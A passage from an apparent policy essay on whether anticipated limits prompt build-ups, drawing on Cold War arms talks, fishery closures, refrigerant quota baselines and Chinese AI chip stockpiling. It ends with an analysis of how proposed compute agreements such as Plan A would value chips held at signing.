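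Washington accepted the lower number partly because it was ahead in MIRVs, which the freeze did not count. MIRVs are sets of warheads that can each hit a separate target, and the United States had begun fitting them to its missiles. The briefing notes present it as an advantage that the deal would interrupt Soviet programs without affecting American work on MIRVs or on a new missile submarine.

One of the main reasons for MIRVs was to overwhelm Soviet missile defenses. The United States kept deploying them after the 1972 treaty removed most of that reason, and the Soviet Union then put MIRVs on its own, larger missiles. By the mid-1970s, American planners feared that these could destroy their most accurate land-based missiles in a surprise attack, according to the OSD Historical Office's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*. Kissinger asked whether the United States could let the Soviets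 have more launchers in return for an American lead in launchers with MIRVs. James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, dismissed the idea because he thought the American warheads were not accurate or powerful enough to justify the trade. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, calls the episode "the MIRV-Mistake".

| Weapon | Role in the talks | What happened to it |
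|---|---|---|
| Safeguard missile defense | Washington traded it for limits on both sides' defenses and a launcher freeze | One site opened in 1975 and soon closed |
| MIRVs | Washington kept them out of the 1972 deal | Both sides deployed thousands of warheads |
| Long-range cruise missile | Kissinger backed it in 1973, partly as a chip for the next round | The navy still uses a version, the Tomahawk |
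| Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles | NATO decided on them in 1979 while offering talks | Both sides destroyed all missiles of this class after 1987 |

The weapons that survived were the ones the armed forces wanted regardless of their bargaining value. Safeguard was easy to trade because, by 1972, Congress had almost no reason to fund it except the talks. The cruise missile gained Pentagon supporters once it looked cheap and accurate, and Kissinger then had trouble trading it away. This is an example of Volpe's point that programs become harder to reverse as they mature, from a country where budgets and arguments are public.

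NATO's decision of December 1979 is the closest example in this history of a build-up announced with terms for avoiding it. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO announced that it would station 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles before then. Moscow therefore had four years to negotiate before the deployment began.

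The talks failed at first. In 1982 the American and Soviet negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, privately worked out a deal that would have left each side 75 launchers in Europe, and both governments rejected it. The American missiles began arriving in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out. Four years later the two countries agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

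On those numbers the build-up worked, and the later deal was better for Washington than the earlier one, as Bas and Coe would expect. But Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in between and wanted to cut military spending, so he might have accepted something similar without the American missiles. The Soviet Union gained little leverage from the SS-20. The missile provoked a counter-deployment, and the Soviet Union then had to give up more missiles than the United States.

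### A race to fish before a closure

The clearest measurement of a rush comes from tuna boats. On 1 January 2015, the island nation of Kiribati closed its Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of the central Pacific about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. In *The blue paradox*, McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019) used satellite tracking to find out what boats did in the months before the closure.

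They compared the area with the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, the Line and Gilbert Islands. Those waters are 500 to 1,000 kilometers away, are under the same national rules and have mostly the same tuna. They measured daily fishing hours per 1,000 square kilometers in both areas from 2012 to 2016. They took 1 September 2013 as the date the news got out, because the earliest sign of a possible full closure appeared in Google search data then.

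Until then, fishing in the two areas had followed nearly identical trends. Afterwards it rose by 130 percent in the Phoenix Islands and stayed level in the comparison area. The extra fishing equaled all the fishing that the ban prevented in its first year and a half. Allowing for sea temperature and season barely changed the result. The starting date is the weakest part of the evidence, since nobody knows when the captains heard about the closure or whether they believed it.

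McDermott and colleagues found this surprising, because the area had many competing fleets and no owner. Economists expect boats in such waters to fish until there is no profit left, so a coming ban should give them no reason to fish more. One possible explanation is that Kiribati sold a limited number of fishing days, so some fleets had a partial right to the fish. Another is that experienced crews knew the best spots and had them largely to themselves. Each fleet's increase was roughly proportional to its earlier presence, which fits both explanations. South Korean boats, for example, did most of the fishing both before and after the news.

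McDermott and colleagues calculated that if closures elsewhere caused similar rushes, the share of the world's fisheries that are overfished would temporarily rise from 65 to 72 percent. That assumes fishers everywhere would react as they did in the Phoenix Islands. Lynham (2022), in *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening*, found that they did not off New England, where President Obama created a protected area in September 2016 and most commercial fishing had to stop two months later. Tuna boats did appear inside the area during those two months, at a time of year when none had fished there in the previous two years. But fishing increased just as much in the surrounding waters, so the likelier cause was a good autumn for tuna. Squid and mackerel were out of season. Less than 1 percent of the fishing in any of the three fisheries had taken place inside the area,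 so fishers had little reason to rush.

The Phoenix Islands boats were racing to fish before they lost the chance. Fishers have another reason to race when regulators plan to divide a total catch into individual quotas based on past catches, because every extra fish adds to a boat's later share. American fishery councils try to prevent this by announcing a control date, after which catches may not count toward a quota. Alaska's halibut fishery switched to individual quotas in 1995 but based them on landings between 1984 and 1990, so a boat that fished harder in 1993 gained no extra quota.

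The weakness of a control date is that the notice usually leaves the council free to choose another date or none, so a fisher who expects the council to abandon the date still has a reason to race. Long delays make racing more attractive, because recent entrants become more numerous and have more to lose from an old date. For closures, McDermott and colleagues recommend a different remedy, spending less time designing them. Two months' notice off New England left much less time for a rush than 16 months in the Pacific, though the two areas differ in too many other ways to credit the shorter notice alone.

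### Baseline years for refrigerant gases

The 1987 Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by phasing out the gases that damage it. Manufacturers replaced the worst of these with HCFCs, which do less damage, and later with HFCs, which don't damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. The protocol limits each country's production and use of HCFCs and HFCs to a percentage of what it made and used in certain baseline years.

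| Limit | Agreed | Baseline years |
|---|---|---|
| HCFCs, developing countries | 2007 (faster schedule) | 2009–2010 |
| HFCs, developed countries | 2016 | 2011–2013 |
| HFCs, China and most developing countries | 2016 | 2020–2022 |
| HFCs, India, the Gulf states and some others | 2016 | 2024–2026 |
| Greenhouse gases under the Kyoto Protocol, developed countries | 1997 | mostly 1990 |

Developed countries could not change their baselines because the baseline years were already over, while developing countries knew their baseline years well ahead, with years to prepare. Negotiators gave developing countries later years because many of them were only starting to use the newer gases, and a baseline from 2011 would have held them to a small fraction of what they were going to need. But this also meant that every chemical company in China knew in advance that what it made between 2020 and 2022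 would count toward the baseline.

China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) reports that refrigerant makers had already seen prices rise when quotas made HCFCs scarce, and that some sped up construction to have HFC plants ready in time. In 2019 alone they added capacity for 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, the HFC in most new Chinese air conditioners. In a stockbroker's report, *制冷剂* ("Refrigerants"), Tang, Zhang and Xing (2024) calculate that R32 capacity grew by 62 percent between 2018 and 2022. The market could not absorb the output, and in 2022 the plants ran at about half capacity.

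Then the companies cut prices to sell as much as they could. The largest, Juhua, sold 46 percent more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019 at prices 32 percent lower, so its revenue from them barely changed. Its net profit fell from 899 million yuan to 95 million. By the end of the baseline period, Securities Times reported, R32 cost about 18,000 yuan a tonne to make and sold for 12,000 to 14,000. Managers told the newspaper they had accepted losses to secure quotas. Yonghe had stopped making R32 a month or two earlier because it thought its output already guaranteed enough quota. A representative of Sanmei asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected quotas.

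The losses could still be a sensible investment. A company's quota was its average verified output over the three years, so making one more tonne in each of those years earned the right to make one more tonne every year afterwards. At a loss of 5,000 yuan a tonne, that right cost 15,000 yuan. Quotas stay frozen for five full years before the first cut, of 10 percent, in 2029. A profit of 3,000 yuan a tonne would repay the cost by then, ignoring interest. R32 prices rose steadily in 2024 and 2025, according to the Chinese appliance association CHEAA.

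It is much less clear that China as a whole raised its baseline. The 2024 production quotas listed by Tang and colleagues reflect verified average output in 2020–2022. Weighted by each gas's standard warming factor, they total about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. Hu (2023), in *Alternative routes to green low carbon refrigerant transformation*, puts 2019 production at 1.6 billion. The two figures may not cover exactly the same gases, so they do not prove that output fell, but they make a large national increase unlikely. Peking University (2019) reported that China's HFC use had been growing by about 20 percent a year before the agreement took effect, so some growth would have been normal anyway.

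The likely reason is that companies needed buyers for the gas. The pandemic held down demand in the baseline years, so companies mostly took customers from one another, and the rush redistributed quota within China more than it added to the total. There may still have been some padding, since China's HFC exports fell by about 12 percent in 2023, the first year that did not count toward the baseline.

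A formula raised China's limit more reliably than the price war did. It lets each developing country add 65 percent of its old HCFC baseline to its HFC average. This addition makes up roughly a quarter of China's production baseline of 1.85 billion tonnes. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* criticizes the resulting limit for letting China's HFC use grow. But the government did not hand out the whole addition in 2024.

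The HCFC baseline of 2009–2010 gave companies the same incentive, but a rise in HCFC output in those years would be weak evidence that they acted on it, because demand was also high. Tang and colleagues attribute this partly to a subsidy for rural households buying appliances, which China extended to the whole country in early 2009.

Baselines set in the past have a drawback too, because they can go out of date. American HFC limits, which began in 2022, rest largely on activity in 2011–2013, when the country's factories produced large amounts. EPA's *Analysis of HFC Allocation Program Data for 2022-2025* (2026) shows that production has been far below its limit since 2022, though consumption has stayed close to its own, lower limit. The Kyoto Protocol had a worse version of this problem. Nobody could cheat its 1990 baseline, but it was out of date by the time the protocol was agreed in 1997.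 Russian and Ukrainian emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy after 1990, so the limit gave both countries a huge surplus of permits that they had done nothing to earn.

### When anticipation produced a rush

People rushed to expand when the notice they had was long enough for them to do so before the relevant date. Sixteen months was plenty for tuna boats, which only had to change course, and three years was enough for a chemical company to build a plant, but a few months was too short to build a battleship. The same notice can therefore be harmless for one technology and encourage a buildup in another.

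Rushing also worked only if whoever rushed kept the gain. Chinese companies earned quota for their own output, and fleets in the Phoenix Islands kept the fish they caught. At Washington, Britain and the United States took compensation for the Mutsu, so finishing it early did not improve Japan's position relative to them. Few negotiators can get such compensation, because they need something of their own that they can add quickly. The Americans had ships on the slipways that they had just offered to destroy.

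It also mattered whether people believed the limit was coming. Chinese companies had already been through one round of quotas and knew the next would be real, whereas the admirals of 1921 had seen two conferences fail. This is a problem for anyone planning an agreement, because the preparations that make a limit credible also give people a reason to get ready for it.

China based its quotas on output, so idle capacity counted for little. Juhua had 26 percent of the country's R32 capacity at the end of 2021, and its main subsidiary received 35 percent of the 2024 quota, presumably because it ran its plants closer to full capacity than its competitors did. The need to find buyers also limited how much companies could raise their output. Demand would not limit a buildup in the same way if quotas were based on installed machines, whether centrifuges or AI chips, because a government can buy and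 install machines that nobody needs yet.

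## What states and companies are doing with AI chips now

According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, because demand exceeds supply and new factories take years to build. Any build-up meant as leverage would therefore be hard to distinguish from a very large commercial expansion.

### How much compute there is and who has it

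Analysts usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) that would match a given set of chips in peak speed. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the world total at about 20 million. According to excerpts in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, the New York Times reported in July 2026 that there were about 20 million AI chips and that the number would double roughly every nine months, reaching 200 million by the end of 2028. The newspaper took its figure from Epoch AI, so it probably also measures computing power and not the number of chips.

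Epoch AI found that the AI computing capacity companies add each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024. The total stock may not grow at the same pace, but it is still growing very fast. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

Estimates of each country's share depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to work out where chips ended up, while Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns them to the companies that own them. An older study, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only a sample of large AI supercomputers.

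| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Compute by destination, since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by owner, end of 2025 | 71% for five companies | just over 5% |
| Large AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI reports that their combined share was 63 percent at the start of 2024. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly five times as much as two years earlier, but their share fell because others grew faster. The 1.16 million excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents by then, most likely about 660,000. Adding the middle estimate gives China roughly 9 percent of the world total, close to the customs figure.

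The gap between individual data centers is even wider. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts that at 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as many as all Chinese companies legally owned at the end of 2025.

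The laboratories that build the most advanced models use only a minority of the world's compute. The rest runs recommendation systems, search features and cloud services for other customers. Its owners could switch much of it to training, so the whole stock is latent capacity in the sense used for uranium plants.

### Commerce, advantage or leverage

Commercial demand is enough to explain why American companies are expanding so quickly, whether or not anyone expects arms-control talks. According to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), the largest American technology companies will spend roughly $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2 percent of the country's economic output. The paper models a 100-megawatt American data center worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. At full capacity, it would earn nearly $200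 million a month. Opening it a year late would cost $543 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost.

The government plays a larger part in China. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang was in charge of a drive for self-sufficiency in chips, and that Chinese manufacturers aimed to raise output of advanced wafers from about 30,000 a month to more than 500,000 by 2030. This drive looks more like Iran's centrifuge program than anything in the United States does, since a government is paying for capacity that the market would not yet supply. But China has an obvious reason to want that capacity, because Washington keeps cutting off its access to foreign chips.

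A government building up AI chips for leverage would probably state its terms and adjust its pace to the talks. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly said what would make it stop adding chips, and the pace has not followed diplomacy. Epoch AI links the 2023 surge to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and thinks a possible recent slowdown may be a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

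Some strategists connect a lead in compute with the terms of a later deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most explicit case in his 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to build a lead so clear that China would know it could not win. Washington would then offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and leave China's internal affairs alone. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

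Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, is mainly about keeping the United States ahead in AI, with a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It calls for tighter export controls, action against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and more exports of American AI. The paper discusses bargaining only briefly. It describes a lead as a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states", and in its hopeful scenario the United States gains "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. It does not specify the terms or what Washington would give in return. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so it would have a reason to favor these policies even if no deal followed.

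Phillips-Robins and colleagues, by contrast, argue for keeping the center of AI development in democratic countries. They call for a shift in relative progress, not faster building overall, and propose that democracies cooperate with each other on safety research and incident reporting. CNAS does use the word "leverage," but to mean the power the United States has to decide who gets chips because they are scarce.

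Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want compute to give the United States a permanently stronger position if talks fail. Neither proposes building it as a bargaining chip to be given up later, as Safeguard was. A stronger position could get Washington better terms, but it also makes American promises of restraint harder to believe. Chinese negotiators would know that a country with a two-year lead could break an agreement and be far ahead before the other side recovered.

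### Stockpiling before export controls

Chinese companies' purchases before American export controls took effect are the closest thing to direct evidence of a rush. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, and has tightened the rules several times. Buyers could often tell that new restrictions were coming.

The figures below for chipmaking tools are Chinese customs data, as reported by Semafor, The Edge Singapore and Mobile World Live. The memory figures come from *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis. The figures for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the controls, come from Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*.

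| Period | Purchases | Restriction ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Almost $40 billion of chipmaking tools, up 14% | American, Japanese and Dutch limits |
| December 2023 | $1.1 billion of Dutch lithography machines, up almost 1,000% on a year earlier | Dutch limits from January 2024 |
| January to July 2024 | $25.9 billion of chipmaking tools, up 44% | Wider American limits |
| December 2024 | 7 million stacks of memory from Samsung | Limits announced on 2 December, binding on 31 December |
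| January to March 2025 | Orders for at least $16 billion of H20 chips | Ban on H20 sales in April 2025 |

The yearly totals are the weakest evidence of stockpiling. The 44 percent rise in 2024 looks smaller compared with the same months of 2022, when imports were $21.6 billion, and China was also building factories for ordinary chips. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* nevertheless concludes that American controls "fueled rampant stockpiling" of foreign equipment. The purchases just before a known deadline are more convincing, because ordinary demand would not explain a tenfold jump in lithography imports in the last month before the Dutch rules took effect.

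The best example of buying ahead of limits is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Samsung supplied China with 11.4 million stacks in all, 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of the limits and the deadline. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* values that month's purchases at over $1 billion. Patel and colleagues blame the American government and the press for signaling the limits many months in advance. Samsung also gained from the rush, since it had failed to win much business from Western chip designers and had stock to sell.

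Japan and the Netherlands often matched American limits on chipmaking tools about six months late, or not at all, and Patel and colleagues describe Chinese companies ordering years' worth of equipment in the meantime. The memory maker CXMT bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected Washington to blacklist it. Washington had still not done so when Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025.

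The H20 orders are harder to interpret. TechNode (2025), citing Nikkei Asia, gives a lower figure of $12 billion for about a million chips, and only several billion dollars' worth had reached China before the April restrictions. The chip was also good for its price, but KrASIA quotes an executive at a supplier to ByteDance and Alibaba as saying of the buyers, "They knew it was coming." Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia was left with H20 stock it could not sell and wrote off $4.5 billion.

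The memory stockpile let Huawei keep making AI chips for longer. Counting other suppliers and routes, China had 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Huawei had also obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in breach of the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will use up its foreign stocks in 2026. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips this year, about 430,000 of them with the last of the stockpiled memory and some that was smuggled in during 2025. Even with that memory, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

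These buyers were racing to buy before they lost the chance, like the tuna fleets in the Phoenix Islands. None seems to have wanted something to trade away, and they weren't trying to earn a bigger quota, as the Chinese refrigerant makers were. The episode is poor evidence that countries build up compute for leverage, but it is good evidence about timing. A month was too short to do anything useful about a battleship, but it was long enough to move memory for almost 900,000 AI chips, because the goods already existed and the seller was willing.

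### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their technology industry. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to give up any chips. President Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and a dialogue on AI between the two governments followed. At the start of December 2026, the two countries had no agreement limiting compute.

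Chips have mattered more in trade talks, as something China wants to buy. In 2025 Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory. Patel and colleagues point out that the negotiators did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, which suggests that China lacked memory most. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said that resuming Nvidia's sales to China was necessary to restart Chinese shipments of rare-earth minerals and magnets. China's leverage came from minerals that American factories needed immediately, much as Iran's in 2026 came from the Strait of Hormuz rather than from centrifuges.

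A "chips for safety" bargain would connect the two sets of talks. Washington would loosen its export controls in return for Beijing's commitments on AI safety. The bargain is attractive because China has already shown that it wants the chips, and the United States could stop later shipments if China broke its word. But China would keep any chips already delivered, and its safety commitments would have to hold for years. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, for every H200 chip that goes to China, the United States loses more compute than China gains, because the same production capacity could have made better chips for American buyers. In its paper, Anthropic instead expects safety talks to go best when the United States has a large lead and China has less access to chips.

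The prospect of such a deal would give both sides a reason to build leverage beforehand. China would need American chips less, and could refuse a poor offer, if it had already stockpiled chips or built its own factories. The United States could tighten its export controls first, then offer to lift the new restrictions in the talks. A government can impose restrictions quickly and at almost no cost to its budget, which makes them a much cheaper source of leverage than a data center, though its own exporters lose sales.

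The newest US restriction on AI chips could be read as an attempt to gain leverage before talks. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in places such as Malaysia, because the earlier rules covered only physical exports. The new rule requires data centers abroad to identify their users if they serve companies from China and several other countries. It also adds license requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Trump left the same day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year.

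The timing is weak evidence of a bargaining motive, however. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to close the same loophole by 369 votes to 22, and in August the Tom's Hardware article *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had described a coming rule. If officials had wanted the rule as leverage for the meeting, they would probably also have said what China could do to have it lifted.

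The rule leaves time for a rush. Shipments in transit on 19 November may arrive until 21 December, and data centers have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Customers can't store rented computing time, so they can rush only by training models sooner. But according to the first reports, $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, which suggests a retreat.

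### How chips differ from centrifuges

Iran's government owned its centrifuges and could switch them off as a signal. Private companies own most AI chips, and Epoch AI's figure for China covers chips sold to Chinese companies, not chips owned by the state. A government that wanted more chips before talks would have to buy them or persuade companies to, and one that wanted to offer a pause would have to impose it on some of its richest firms. This makes a deliberate build-up less likely, but it also makes a slowdown less likely, because companies would keep expanding during the talks. If an agreement divided a national limit among companies according to what each one owned, they would also have their own reason to expand quickly before it took effect, as Chinese refrigerant makers did.

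Whether a data center is profitable affects this calculation more than who owns it. In the worked example, the builder spent 0.04 to raise its share from 0.40 to 0.50. A data center that pays for itself has no net cost to its country, so even a small gain in leverage would be worth having. But most of that capacity would exist anyway, and no change in the negotiating rules could have prevented the leverage it brings. Profit also makes compute hard to give up. All the centrifuges Iran kept in 2015 did less than half a million dollars' worth of work a year at market prices, while a single 100-megawatt data center can earn that in a couple of hours. Safeguard was easier to trade away because Congress was closely divided over paying for it. AI data centers pay for themselves and have rich owners to defend them, so a Chinese negotiator would have good reason to doubt an American offer to close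 some.

Unlike uranium, chips also go out of date. Nvidia claims that its newest design, Rubin, does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the one before it. If the world's stock of compute doubled every nine months, a country that held 10 percent of it and stopped buying would have 5 percent after nine months and 2.5 percent after 18. So hoarding chips for talks that may be years away is a poor investment, and a government that wants a high count on a particular date would do better to buy shortly before it. Once in force, an agreement that stopped the arrival of newer chips would weaken this effect, because old chips would keep their relative value for much longer.

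A late rush would run into shortages, though, because factories for chips and memory take years to build. A few months' notice could do little to raise world output, so buyers would mostly compete for the existing supply. Installing the chips would also take time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data center takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. A country could still fill a warehouse quickly if other buyers' chips were for sale, but it would lose revenue every month the chips sat in storage, and they would grow more outdated.

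China still needs foreign parts for much of its AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Washington can therefore respond to a Chinese build-up by withholding components. Iran, by contrast, could make its own centrifuges, so its opponents had to use sanctions, sabotage or bombs to stop it from adding more. Withholding components is far less dangerous than an attack and easier to threaten believably. But the threat also encourages China to buy early whenever a supplier is willing, and to pay for its own factories even when foreign chips are cheaper.

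The United States also depends on foreign suppliers. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips in Taiwan, and two of Nvidia's three main suppliers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor trade, but a crisis over Taiwan would hurt both countries. A large stock of installed chips would be more useful to whichever country expected to lose its supply first, and it would be useful even if the two governments never discussed a limit.

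## What draft AI agreements would do to the incentive

Researchers have drafted agreements to limit compute, but Washington and Beijing are not negotiating one. Each draft gives some value to the chips a country holds on the day it signs, though none is mainly about build-ups. A government that expected such an agreement could work out that value in advance.

### The reserve in Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed draft, Plan A, in July 2026. The group's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree around 2029 to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Companies then develop AI more slowly and in the open, and pause in the mid-2030s when it reaches the level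 of top human experts. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains that the two governments would jointly supervise the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centers that the other side can audit. The group behind the plan thinks the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.

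Compute would keep growing under the plan Kokotajlo describes in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal failed, he argues, the two sides should destroy whatever compute they had added since signing. The United States would build its new data centers somewhere like Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own somewhere like Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them a code. Each country would keep a reserve, called cold storage, that the other could not destroy.

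The size of that reserve depends on what each country held before the deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by the researcher Tom Davidson, puts the reserve shares at 80 percent for the United States, 8 percent for China and 12 percent for everyone else. The working stock of compute would be split much more evenly by 2040, at 35, 20 and 45 percent. Plan A therefore uses stock-based allocation to set each country's reserve, but not its limit.

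If China doubled its holdings before signing and nobody else added any, it would have 16 units out of 108 instead of 8 out of 100, and its share of the reserve would rise from 8 to 14.8 percent.

| Before signing | United States | China | Others | American reserve as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds | 80% | 8% | 12% | 10 |
| China doubles | 74.1% | 14.8% | 11.1% | 5 |
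| United States doubles | 88.9% | 4.4% | 6.7% | 20 |
| Both double | 85.1% | 8.5% | 6.4% | 10 |

If both sides double their chip reserves, their relative position is unchanged, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but each has twice as many chips to race with if the deal fails. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, which implies that doubling the reserves would make it about 1.6 times as fast.

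Adding the same number of chips raises a small holder's share more than a large holder's. If China added chips equal to 1 percent of the world's stock, its share would rise by 0.9 percentage points, while the same addition by the United States would raise the American share by only 0.2. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies could have doubled their legal holdings with about as many chips as the Colossus 2 data center contains. By 2029, doubling them would take far more chips, and export controls limit what China can buy.

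The same design makes chips less valuable as leverage once the deal is signed. Only chips installed before signing add to the reserve their owner would keep if the deal broke down. Later chips may earn just as much money, but the rival can destroy them, so they give the owner more to lose. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that China might even gain an advantage if everyone lost their compute, because its economy might depend less on chips than the American one. In that case, a large American stock would be a weakness.

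Because chips lose so much of their bargaining value overnight, governments would have a strong reason to buy before the deadline, and they would have plenty of notice. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring data centers to take one or two years to develop, and Kokotajlo imagines hundreds of officials working out the arrangement over a long period. The Chinese companies that stockpiled memory in 2024 needed only a month. If negotiators measured holdings at the end of a two-year preparation period, the reserve would reflect whatever each side had bought in the meantime.

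Chips acquired before signing are also easier to hide, because inspectors would later be watching the factories. In a comment under Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a survey of the debate, a defender of the plan estimates that a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading laboratories had before the deal, even if its government had planned the diversion well in advance. The commenter gives such a project about a 10 percent chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040, and the deal about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or badly degrading by then. On these estimates, the reserve is a more important reason to build than the hidden chips.

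Hidden chips can also prevent a deal. Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could leave even the Chinese government unsure where its country's chips are, and so unable to prove its good faith. The reserve might help a little, because China would have to declare smuggled chips to have them counted. By the middle estimate given earlier, declaring them would have raised its counted holdings at the end of 2025 by more than half.

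For now, few governments are likely to buy chips in anticipation of Plan A. Plan A puts the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, and the earlier cases suggest that people rush to build up only when they believe a limit is coming.

### The dry-tinder objection

Davidson's main objection in the Forethought essay is that the chips added after signing would make any later intelligence explosion much faster. Under Plan A, software progress slows from about 2030, but the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Since each tenfold increase speeds up the explosion about five times, it would be 25 times as fast if the deal failed in 2033 and about 600 times as fast if it failed in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Researchers would also have published algorithms that the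 parties had banned as too dangerous, and a government that broke the deal could start using them immediately.

These speeds are probably too high. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some research takes a fixed amount of time, so extra chips won't speed up an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. But Kokotajlo accepts the basic problem. In his example, a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away in 2033, so he wants the new data centers destroyed if the deal breaks down.

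Davidson doubts that governments would destroy a cheater's data centers, because they would expect to lose their own in retaliation. The same fear keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other. Enforcement would also leave China further behind the United States. If the United States broke the deal in 2040, China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much after both sides had destroyed the new data centers. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the physical economy.

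A build-up before signing would therefore change how believable each side's threat is, although Forethought does not make this point. If China had doubled its holdings, destruction would leave it with a fifth of American compute instead of a tenth, and it would be readier to punish American cheating. If the United States had doubled its holdings, China would be left with a twentieth and would have even less reason to act. A Chinese build-up could thus make American cheating less likely, but it would also make cheating safer for China by giving it a larger reserve.

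Kokotajlo's relevant reply is that destruction is supposed to be very costly. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he says he wants governments to use it only as a last resort, for example when a major power believes a rival is about to disempower it completely, and not to threaten it over a tariff. That is a good reason to think governments would not use it lightly, but it does little to show that they would use it within days, as they would have to under Davidson's numbers. They would also find the emergency hard to recognize. *Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts a missile launch, which radar can detect, with dangerous AI research, which experts would argue about.

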